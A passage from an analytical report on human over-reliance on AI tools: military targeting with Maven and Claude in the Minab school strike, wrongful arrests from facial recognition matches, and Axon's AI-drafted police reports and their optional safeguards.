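Defense One describes the US targeting process in six steps, again following Joshi. The examples in the last column are invented to show what someone might ask a language model to do at each step.

| Step | Who does it | What they do | Possible task for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander | Asks for targeting options in a given scenario | Turn the request into search terms |
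| 2 | Intelligence staff | Build a database of possible targets and "no strike" lists of sites such as schools | Summarise the file on one site |
| 3 | "Weaponeer" | Matches targets with available munitions | List missiles that could destroy a two-storey building |
| 4 | Lawyer | Tells the commander the consequences of various strikes | Find earlier advice on naval bases |
| 5 | Strategy and plans staff | Turn the database into a war plan | Rank 400 sites by importance |
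| 6 | Operations staff | Issue orders to the units | Check that the coordinates in an order match the plan |

A model could do all six tasks perfectly and the missile would still hit the school. Judging the strike as a whole would require knowing what the building was used for that week, who was inside at that hour and what the military stood to gain. None of the tasks supplies that information or requires that judgement. A model might reliably refuse to help attack a school, but a request about Minab would have described the target as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, so that refusal would not have applied.

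The people in the process had a similar problem. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, a lawyer who trusts it will give sound advice about a naval facility, and a weaponeer will choose a suitable missile for one. Six reviewers may catch little more than one would if they rely on each other's work. Suppose each has an even chance of noticing that a building is a school. The chance that all six miss it is 1 in 64 if they check independently, but 1 in 2 if five of them rely on what the first one wrote.

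This limitation comes from how people divide up the work, and a model given a different task might have caught the mistake. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school and that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. But someone would have had to give a model access to the target list and current public information, ask it to compare them, and act on what it found.

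### How the old entry survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of possible targets. Each site has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff.

Satellite pictures had shown the change for years. According to the newspaper's analysis, a wall had separated the school from the rest of the base since 2015, the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool had no link to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody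 corrected the database entry.

The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The DIA had also paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, according to The New York Times.

The no-strike list was supposed to protect schools even if the target database was wrong. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP (2026) that officials knew the list was out of date. The centre had been updating it until Hegseth cut its staff.

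The military had further chances to find the error shortly before the attack. Reviewers normally check planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Albergotti's sources said that someone without older photographs to compare would have had little reason to doubt the target. US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Centcom vetted the target.

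In a more damaging report in July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had, for "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence about targets in Iran was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The military's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts telling staff to re-verify old information (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If this is right, the commanders knew they were relying on old information, although they did not know that the building was a school.

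### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, a school day in Iran. Teachers in Minab started asking parents by phone to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close, according to AP. Some parents were at the school when the missiles hit. The provincial governor put the attack at about 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile struck.

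A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that two US cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name but allows for up to 168. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* gives 156. Iranian state media has reported several figures, including 168 and 175.

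The lower counts are probably more accurate because Airwars checked individual identities. Iran's government kept most foreign journalists out, shut down the internet and used the deaths in its propaganda. The differences between the counts don't affect the explanation of how the strike happened.

### From "human error" to over-reliance on AI

On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials told the newspaper the cause was probably "human error in wartime", not new technology. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which an official expected to take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. A week later Albergotti's sources also blamed people, specifically the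 analysts who compile target lists.

This early account has good support. The entry for Minab was wrong before anyone connected Claude to Maven, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. But the officials spoke less than two weeks after the strike, before interviews for the formal investigation had begun.

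An officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". But Cohen's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the full intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One of them accused the Pentagon of being "in damage control". A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

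The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. It found that they had been reckless, as Anzalone (2026) quotes in *UN Report*, because they attacked without doing enough to find out what the building was. The mission did not need to show that they knew children were inside, so some headlines, which said that the US had targeted a school intentionally, can give the wrong impression. The investigators wrote to Washington three times without receiving an answer, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

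Three days later Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased review, citing people involved in it. They blamed stale intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and excessive trust in AI. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, Maven had recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day, and some Centcom staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

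The March and September accounts are mostly consistent and differ only on whether new technology played a part. Trusting a program too much is also a human error, and Bloomberg's sources added a reason why nobody caught the old mistake. Those sources took part in the review, so they probably knew more than officials did in March, though they too were anonymous. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, has a headline that goes beyond the evidence, since AI was one of three causes and the Pentagon has not officially blamed anything.

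The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site Focus about Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent and that Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team assessed the Minab site. The cuts cannot explain how the mistake arose, because the entry had been wrong for years before Hegseth made them, but they removed a group that might have found it. A team of ten could not have examined 1,000 targets closely, although it might have started with the sites whose entries were oldest.

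The Pentagon had still not published the findings of its review on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Members of Congress had demanded them on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. By contrast, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

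The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for Minab. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, while President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us."

### The check that staff expected from Maven

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to people involved in the review. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

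If Palantir's description is accurate, these officers were relying on Maven for something it was not intended to do. They apparently assumed that the program made a check that it didn't. The assumption was understandable, because Maven combines more than 150 data sources, as Kalinin notes, and an officer who sees a ranked list may suppose that the program has compared them and resolved any conflicts. But a program can rank a naval base highly without checking whether the site is still one.

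Palantir is right that the military is responsible for its own database, but the company's position is weaker on warnings. A program that recommends a site can show how old its information is, and its maker can tell users plainly which checks the program does not perform. The public does not know what Palantir told Centcom's staff about this.

CNN's report of bypassed alerts suggests that some warnings about old data did exist, though news accounts do not make clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven. Both reports could be true even if they did, because an alert that nobody has verified an entry since 2018 is different from a warning that the site now has a playground. Commanders may find the first kind easy to dismiss if it appears on hundreds of targets.

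After the strike, Palantir added a feature that reviews the underlying intelligence again and looks for reasons to rule out a target. It is meant to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed", according to a Bloomberg passage that Erfan quotes. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. That fairly describes the feature, but adding it does not prove that Palantir was at fault. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. The addition does suggest that such a check was technically possible and that the military could have asked for it earlier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

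The new feature was one of dozens of changes that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also cites Bloomberg. The military now uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its rules for refreshing old targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst removes a school from one day's list but nobody changes the database entry, the school may reappear in the next plan. Staff may also check less carefully because they know the feature is there.

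### How much time each target allowed

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Taking the figure as exactly 1,000, the average interval was

$$\frac{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}}{1{,}000\ \text{targets}} = 86.4\ \text{seconds per target}$$

Nobody could seriously review a target in 86 seconds, but a military can use many reviewers at once. Centcom has not said how many people reviewed targets. If, hypothetically, 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had 20 × 86.4 seconds, or about 29 minutes, per target.

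That is far longer than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer said he spent on each name from Lavender. It is enough time to compare an old satellite picture with a recent one and search a public map for a school, but probably not to trace a site's whole intelligence history through several unconnected databases. The calculation also assumes that the teams took no breaks and that the military struck every target they examined.

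The teams could also have started their reviews before the war. US and Israeli planners had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and 20 teams reviewing 1,000 targets in the 48 hours before the war would have had nearly an hour for each. The pace of the first day is therefore a poor excuse for failing to check a fixed building. But The Washington Post's sources said planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks, and that some older targets may not have been vetted again.

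Generating targets faster puts more pressure on the people who check them. If Maven can produce a list of 1,000 targets in minutes but a proper check of each still takes an hour, 20 teams need 50 hours to finish. The commander can wait, find more reviewers, strike fewer targets or accept shorter checks. In a war that depends on surprise, shorter checks are tempting because the errors they miss may not be apparent until after the attack. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, asked at a Stanford workshop in June.

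### Was the principle of a human decision obeyed?

In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the use of Claude in Iran had not broken Anthropic's policies. He said he thought "the principle that was obeyed here is a human makes the final decision." He also said that the company had no access and that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) argues that the two statements are hard to reconcile, because a company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether anyone followed the principle.

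That criticism is correct about what Anthropic could verify, but Amodei may still have been right. US rules require people to approve targets, normally at the level of a three-star commander, and Cooper had said publicly that people made the final decisions. Bloomberg later also described Maven as informing a human decision. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. The Pentagon has not said who approved the strike, so none of this is direct evidence about it, but there is no sign that software launched the missiles on its own.

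But the principle sets a low standard. An officer who approves a strike on a supposed naval facility has made the final decision, even if the information is years old and the officer has no practical way to discover the mistake. Under Anthropic's public rules for other high-risk uses, a reviewer should be able to evaluate the output. By that standard, the review at Minab was inadequate if the officers relied on Maven to find stale data, and worse if they ignored warnings about it.

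Defense One objects that Amodei's emphasis on reliability, in defending the ban on autonomous killing, is too narrow. Even a perfectly accurate summary of the Minab file would have repeated its claim that the site was a military facility. Improving Claude would not have helped unless someone had also asked it to check the file against outside evidence, and Anthropic had no say in which tasks Centcom gave Claude.

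## Facial recognition matches as grounds for arrest

American police officers can use software to compare a face from a security camera with a large collection of photographs. Vendors and police policies commonly describe a match as an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but is not by itself grounds for arrest. This rule is much like the military's requirement that a person approve each target. Officers have nonetheless arrested people based on a match and little else.

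### How a search works

Facial recognition software turns each face into a long list of numbers. Developers train it to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person and different lists for different people. To run a search, an officer submits a picture of the suspect. The program compares the list for that picture with the list for every photograph in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots or driving licence photos, then scores each photograph for similarity and ranks them.

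A threshold is the lowest score the system will report. Grother, who presents the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) face recognition tests, distinguishes searches with a threshold from "investigation", which has none and returns candidates for a person to review. In his example, the top eight scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016, and a threshold of 3.0 would give the officer one candidate instead of all eight. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page about the NIST tests, treats searching without a threshold as the law enforcement case. It adds that when the person is not in the gallery, the reviewer has to reject every candidate.

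Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches with no threshold. The culprit's photograph is in the gallery in 600 of them, and the software ranks it first in 570 of those, a success rate of 95 per cent. In the other 400 searches the culprit is not in the gallery, but the software still returns whoever looks most like him. The share of first-ranked candidates who are the right person is therefore

$$p \times h = 0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

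where $p$ is the share of searches in which the culprit is in the gallery and $h$ is the share of those in which the software ranks him first. An officer who arrested the first-ranked candidate every time would arrest the wrong person in 430 of the 1,000 cases.

The score can help separate true matches from false ones, but not always. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first, but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one.

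A threshold would remove many of the mistakes but, like a higher cut-off in Lavender, would also lose some correct matches. If the force's threshold kept 500 of the 570 correct matches and 20 wrong ones, 96 per cent of the remaining first-ranked candidates would be right. A detective with no other leads may reasonably prefer the longer, unfiltered list, as long as someone checks the candidates against evidence other than their faces.

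### Why a photo line-up adds little

Police often follow a match by showing a witness the suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people who are not suspects. The witness's choice is not independent of the match, because the software picked the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit and the witness is judging the same resemblance. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation of police face searches, quotes Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, on cases where the software finds a near-double: "Of course they're going to pick him."

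Suppose the police put the first-ranked candidate from each of the 1,000 searches into a line-up, and do the same with 1,000 suspects named in anonymous tips, of whom 570 are also guilty. Suppose witnesses pick 80 per cent of the guilty suspects in both groups, 70 per cent of the innocent people chosen by the software, and only 10 per cent of the innocent people named in tips, who need not look like the culprit.

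| Result of the line-up | Suspects from tips | Suspects from face searches |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked | 456 | 456 |
| Innocent suspects picked | 43 | 301 |
| Share of those picked who are guilty | 91% | 60% |

A witness's choice is strong evidence when the suspect was found through a tip, but after a face search it raises the chance of guilt only from 57 to 60 per cent. These percentages are hypothetical, but the witness's choice will be weaker evidence after a face search whenever the software is good at finding lookalikes.

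An officer who checks a facial recognition match by comparing the two photographs is repeating the software's test. People are not very good at telling similar strangers apart, according to Clare Garvie, a researcher who trains defence lawyers on facial recognition. The order in which the software lists candidates may also influence them. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with prints at the top of a computer's list. Corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or a bank record.

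### The Robert Williams case in Detroit

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The evidence against Robert Williams came from two blurry surveillance photographs, according to Metro Times. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that facial recognition software had wrongly flagged his driving licence photograph.

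The software returned hundreds of possible matches, and Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner who worked for the state of Michigan, picked out Williams. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips. Her training did not prevent the mistake, and she was comparing only faces. The state police told The Washington Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate their leads. In Detroit, the investigators moved on to a photo line-up.

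Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. He sued in April 2021 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The suit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The police department replied that general policies on technology and arrests had applied, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. The department said it had since adopted a specific policy that requires three sign-offs and treats a match only as a tip.

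Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* describes. Officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They may not hold such a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

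The limit on line-ups is the most important of these terms. Under a simple ban on arrests based "solely" on a match, a detective could show the lookalike to a witness and then claim two pieces of evidence. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) notes that the settlement still gave Williams and the ACLU only part of what they wanted.

### What police records show

The Washington Post investigated how often officers skip the required corroboration. Using contracts, news reports and records requests, its reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments, spread across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most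 cases against the department's own policy. Police described one uncorroborated result in a report as a "100% match".

Fifteen of the 23 departments with usable records, or 65 per cent, had made arrests on a match alone, so the practice is widespread, but these figures don't show what share of arrests were made this way. Some departments denied making such arrests but offered no documents to support this. Some of the people arrested were probably guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, police had arrested four people without corroboration, and one of them had pleaded guilty to theft. But an officer who arrests a guilty person on a match alone has still broken the rule, and would have had no way of knowing if the match was wrong.

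The investigation's most detailed case is Christopher Gatlin's. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St Louis and left him with a brain injury. Months later, detective Matthew Shute ran a facial recognition search on a blurry picture of one attacker, with a hood and surgical mask hiding part of his face. The program's manual called for a high-quality image. Under the city's policy, results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to rely on them alone.

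The search returned several names, including Gatlin's, from a gallery of more than 250,000 mugshots. The guard told the police he remembered little. In the line-up he first pointed to another man, but a second detective encouraged him to picture the remaining two men in a stocking cap, and he then chose Gatlin. The police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Questioned in court by Gatlin's lawyer, Shute said he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

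Gatlin's case also shows why the rule is hardest to follow when police most want to use facial recognition. Detectives tend to turn to a blurry picture when they have no fingerprints, useful witnesses or other leads, so they also have little to check the match against. Following the rule may then mean leaving the crime unsolved.

### The wrongful arrests of 2025 and 2026

The Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests by January 2025. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list 14 for the ACLU, including three from 2025:

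- In April, New York City police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.
- In July, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. She was babysitting four young children, and the marshals held her at gunpoint. Lipps spent six months in jail and is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).
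- In August, police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess.

The list has no arrests from 2026, but such cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on it, was arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021 and spent six months in jail. Police in Maryland, a state she had never visited, suspected her of bank fraud. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the mailing list ran a facial recognition search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties were told only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams. The detectives thought the photographs looked alike and did not check where she had been, which they could have learned from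 her social media posts tagged with locations in Oklahoma.

Several of these people lived far from the crime, and at least seven of the arrests followed line-ups that included the person the software had matched. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology and represents some of the people involved, so it has an interest in how it presents the cases, but it gives names, places and dates that others can check.

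People are still suing over older arrests. Robert Dillon, arrested in August 2024 on a warrant from police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, is suing several agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026). A suit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, depends on how the city trained its officers and on their reliance on a private security system, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

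### Why a better algorithm does not solve the problem

The best programs make very few mistakes in tests. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC achieved an error rate of 0.07 per cent in NIST's test with a gallery of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot categories. The announcement emphasises its ranking, which is less useful than an error rate for judging the risk to a suspect.

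These tests measure $h$, how well the software finds someone who is in the gallery. If the software in the earlier example never missed, $h$ would rise from 0.95 to 1, and the share of correct first-ranked candidates would rise from 57 to 60 per cent. The remaining 400 errors would come from searches for people who are not in the gallery. A larger gallery would include more of the culprits, but it would also include more innocent people, and so closer lookalikes.

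A better algorithm can reduce those 400 errors if the police set a threshold. It gives true matches higher scores, so the police can reject more lookalikes while missing fewer culprits. But the police decide whether to use a threshold and choose the picture. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested accuracy under normal police conditions, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list.

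Accuracy also differs between groups. In NIST's 2019 tests, some programs were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as white men, though newer programs may have narrowed the gap in testing. Seven of the eight people in The Washington Post's count of wrongful arrests were Black, but eight known cases are too few to show how much of this is due to the software's errors and how much to differences in whom the police search for and whose photographs they hold.

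The eighth person, Jason Vernau, spent three days in jail even though facial recognition correctly identified him in bank footage. Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000, but a bank investigator had sent them the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing his own cheque for $1,500 on the same day. His lawyer said the police never checked the time of the transaction or Vernau's accounts.

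### Mobile Fortify, a border tool used on the street

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use to identify people they stop. It relies partly on the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP built to check people entering and leaving the country. *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a complaint that Illinois and Chicago filed in January, compares the two systems. At the border, US citizens could decline to be photographed, and CBP kept the pictures of those who agreed only until it had verified their identity.

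An internal document on Mobile Fortify says the app is meant to identify foreigners whom the government can deport. But it also lets agents scan people regardless of citizenship, and says agents will not know a person's citizenship when they first meet them. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that nobody can refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. The move from border posts to the street was therefore official policy, not misuse by agents.

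A 2023 directive from the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both agencies, barred officials from using a match as the sole basis for any law enforcement action and required testing for bias. The department rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, a few months before the app's launch, according to the complaint. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) objects that ICE never did a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app.

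An agent photographs the person, and the app searches for the face. If it finds no match, the agent can scan the person's fingerprints and search another database, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Since the app can return no match, it probably uses a match threshold, but the public does not know how strict that threshold is. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

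In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that an officer may disregard a birth certificate if the app indicates that the holder is a foreigner. Thompson is a political opponent of the administration, and his account of what ICE said is second-hand. The department has declined to confirm or deny its methods and has not published a rule that would settle the question.

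If ICE treats a facial recognition match as a definitive identification, the evidence is against it. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony that agents scanned a woman during a 2025 raid in Oregon and the app returned two different names, both wrong. Wired's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* concludes from department records that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street. The Oregon case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a match can be wrong.

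ICE and CBP had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. Even if it named the wrong person in only one scan in 1,000, it would have made more than 100 misidentifications. At an airport, an officer can check the result against the traveller's passport. Someone on the street may have no documents, or may have a birth certificate that the agent feels free to ignore.

The Illinois complaint alleges several such stops. Agents in Chicago allegedly handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a US citizen walking home from the gym without identification, and put him in their car before a scan led them to accept that he was a citizen. In Aurora, one agent allegedly asked another "Can you do facial?" and appeared to photograph a 16-year-old who had said he was a citizen. The Gutierrez scan apparently produced the right answer, but Illinois objects that agents can scan anyone they meet, without consent or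 any suspicion that would justify it. In February the government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case (Mustafa 2026, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*).

The government has also extended face scanning to local police who work with ICE. In November 2025, CBP launched an app for them that displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a plan that could give more than 1,000 agencies access to an ICE app. It is unclear how the officers would be trained or how a person could challenge a wrong match.

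### The police case for face searches

Police say facial recognition helps them solve difficult cases. The best-known example is the federal investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Investigators treated face matches as leads are supposed to be treated, using them along with large amounts of other evidence, including phone locations and social media posts. The number of convictions is for the whole inquiry, so it does not show how many of those people the police would have missed without the software.

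Clearview AI, a leading supplier, has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools. If so, many departments evidently find face searches useful, but the figure doesn't show how many crimes the searches solve. A proper trial would record every search, including those that led nowhere, and count how many leads other evidence confirmed or ruled out. Few departments keep detailed records of their searches.

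Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the fault lies with officers who arrest people without enough evidence. This is largely right about the cases above, since basic checks would probably have cleared most of the people in The Washington Post's count. But the software contributes to the mistake by finding an innocent person who looks like the culprit and whom the police might never otherwise have considered. A department that buys the software needs stronger checks than it had before.

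### Which rules have changed practice

Written policies requiring corroboration have had limited effect on their own. Most of the 15 departments had such a policy and broke it, as did St Louis. The officer who wants to make the arrest often decides whether the other evidence is sufficient, and a supervisor may never see the original match. In February 2023, three years after arresting Williams, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a false match.

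Detroit's settlement is more promising because a judge can enforce it and because it covers line-ups. Three of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's list took place in Detroit, all before the settlement, which is encouraging but weak evidence because a later case may not have become public yet. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have gone further and banned police use of facial recognition. The European Union limits biometric identification by statute, but American rules still vary by department and state.

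Disclosure to the defence makes the other rules easier to enforce. *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (The Washington Post, 2024) examined records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about facial recognition searches. As of January 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". His lawyer learned of the search from the police report and then challenged both the image and the line-up. A defendant who does not know about the search is more likely to see the witness's choice as independent evidence and may plead guilty.

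Disclosure after an arrest comes too late to prevent it, so the judge who issues the warrant needs the same information. A federal court in Kentucky addressed this on 6 November 2026, in a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. Police had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank at the time. According to his complaint, a match was only a lead under the department's policy.

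Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he saw good reason to think Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violate clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not bind other courts. But it means a detective who relies on a match alone may have to defend the decision personally, whereas in Detroit the city paid.

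## Police reports drafted by AI

A judge who issues an arrest warrant relies heavily on what the police have written. Since April 2024, American officers have been able to have a language model write much of it. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the world's largest producer of body cameras. It turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer must check and sign. Axon designed several safeguards to make officers check carefully, but each police department decides whether to use some of the strictest.

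### From the recording to the signature

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and speech recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The officer chooses which recordings to use and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. They also pick a length, from about 200 to 800 words, and can type or dictate details that the recording missed. An OpenAI language model then writes the narrative, following Axon's instructions.

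Draft One does not analyse the video. If a man was limping, the draft will mention it only if somebody said so. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do, and to repeat what people tell them. This improves the transcript, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the draft. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", the draft may present that as fact even if the video shows the man pulling up his trousers.

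After editing the draft, the officer types their name under a statement that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". In one version of the software, an officer can copy up to half of the draft in short pieces before having to sign.

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) explains that the report influences whether there are grounds for an arrest, whether a judge detains the defendant before trial, and what plea bargain the prosecutor offers. A defendant may accept that bargain before anyone has compared the report with the video. If the case goes to trial, the defence can use differences between the report and the officer's testimony to challenge the officer. By then the officer may have reread the report several times and come to remember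 the model's mistake as something that happened. ACLU lawyers and analysts think better software cannot solve this contamination of memory.

### Safeguards that a department can switch off

| Safeguard | How it works | What the department decides |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | The draft has marked gaps where information is missing, and the officer cannot submit it while any remain | Nothing; Axon describes this as standard |
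| Deliberate errors | The software adds absurd sentences that the officer must remove before submitting the report | Whether to use them |
| Minimum edits | The officer must change a set amount of text | Whether to require this, only recommend it or do neither |
| Signed statement | The officer types their name to confirm the review | The wording |
| Disclosure line | The finished report tells readers that AI helped to write it | Whether to include one, unless the law requires it |

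All of these have weaknesses even when a department uses them. An officer can delete a blank instead of filling it in, and could meet a minimum for edits by rewording harmless sentences. The deliberate errors are easy to spot. The March edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives the example of a spy network made up of "highly trained squirrels". An officer who removes that sentence has read the draft, but may not have compared it with the recording.

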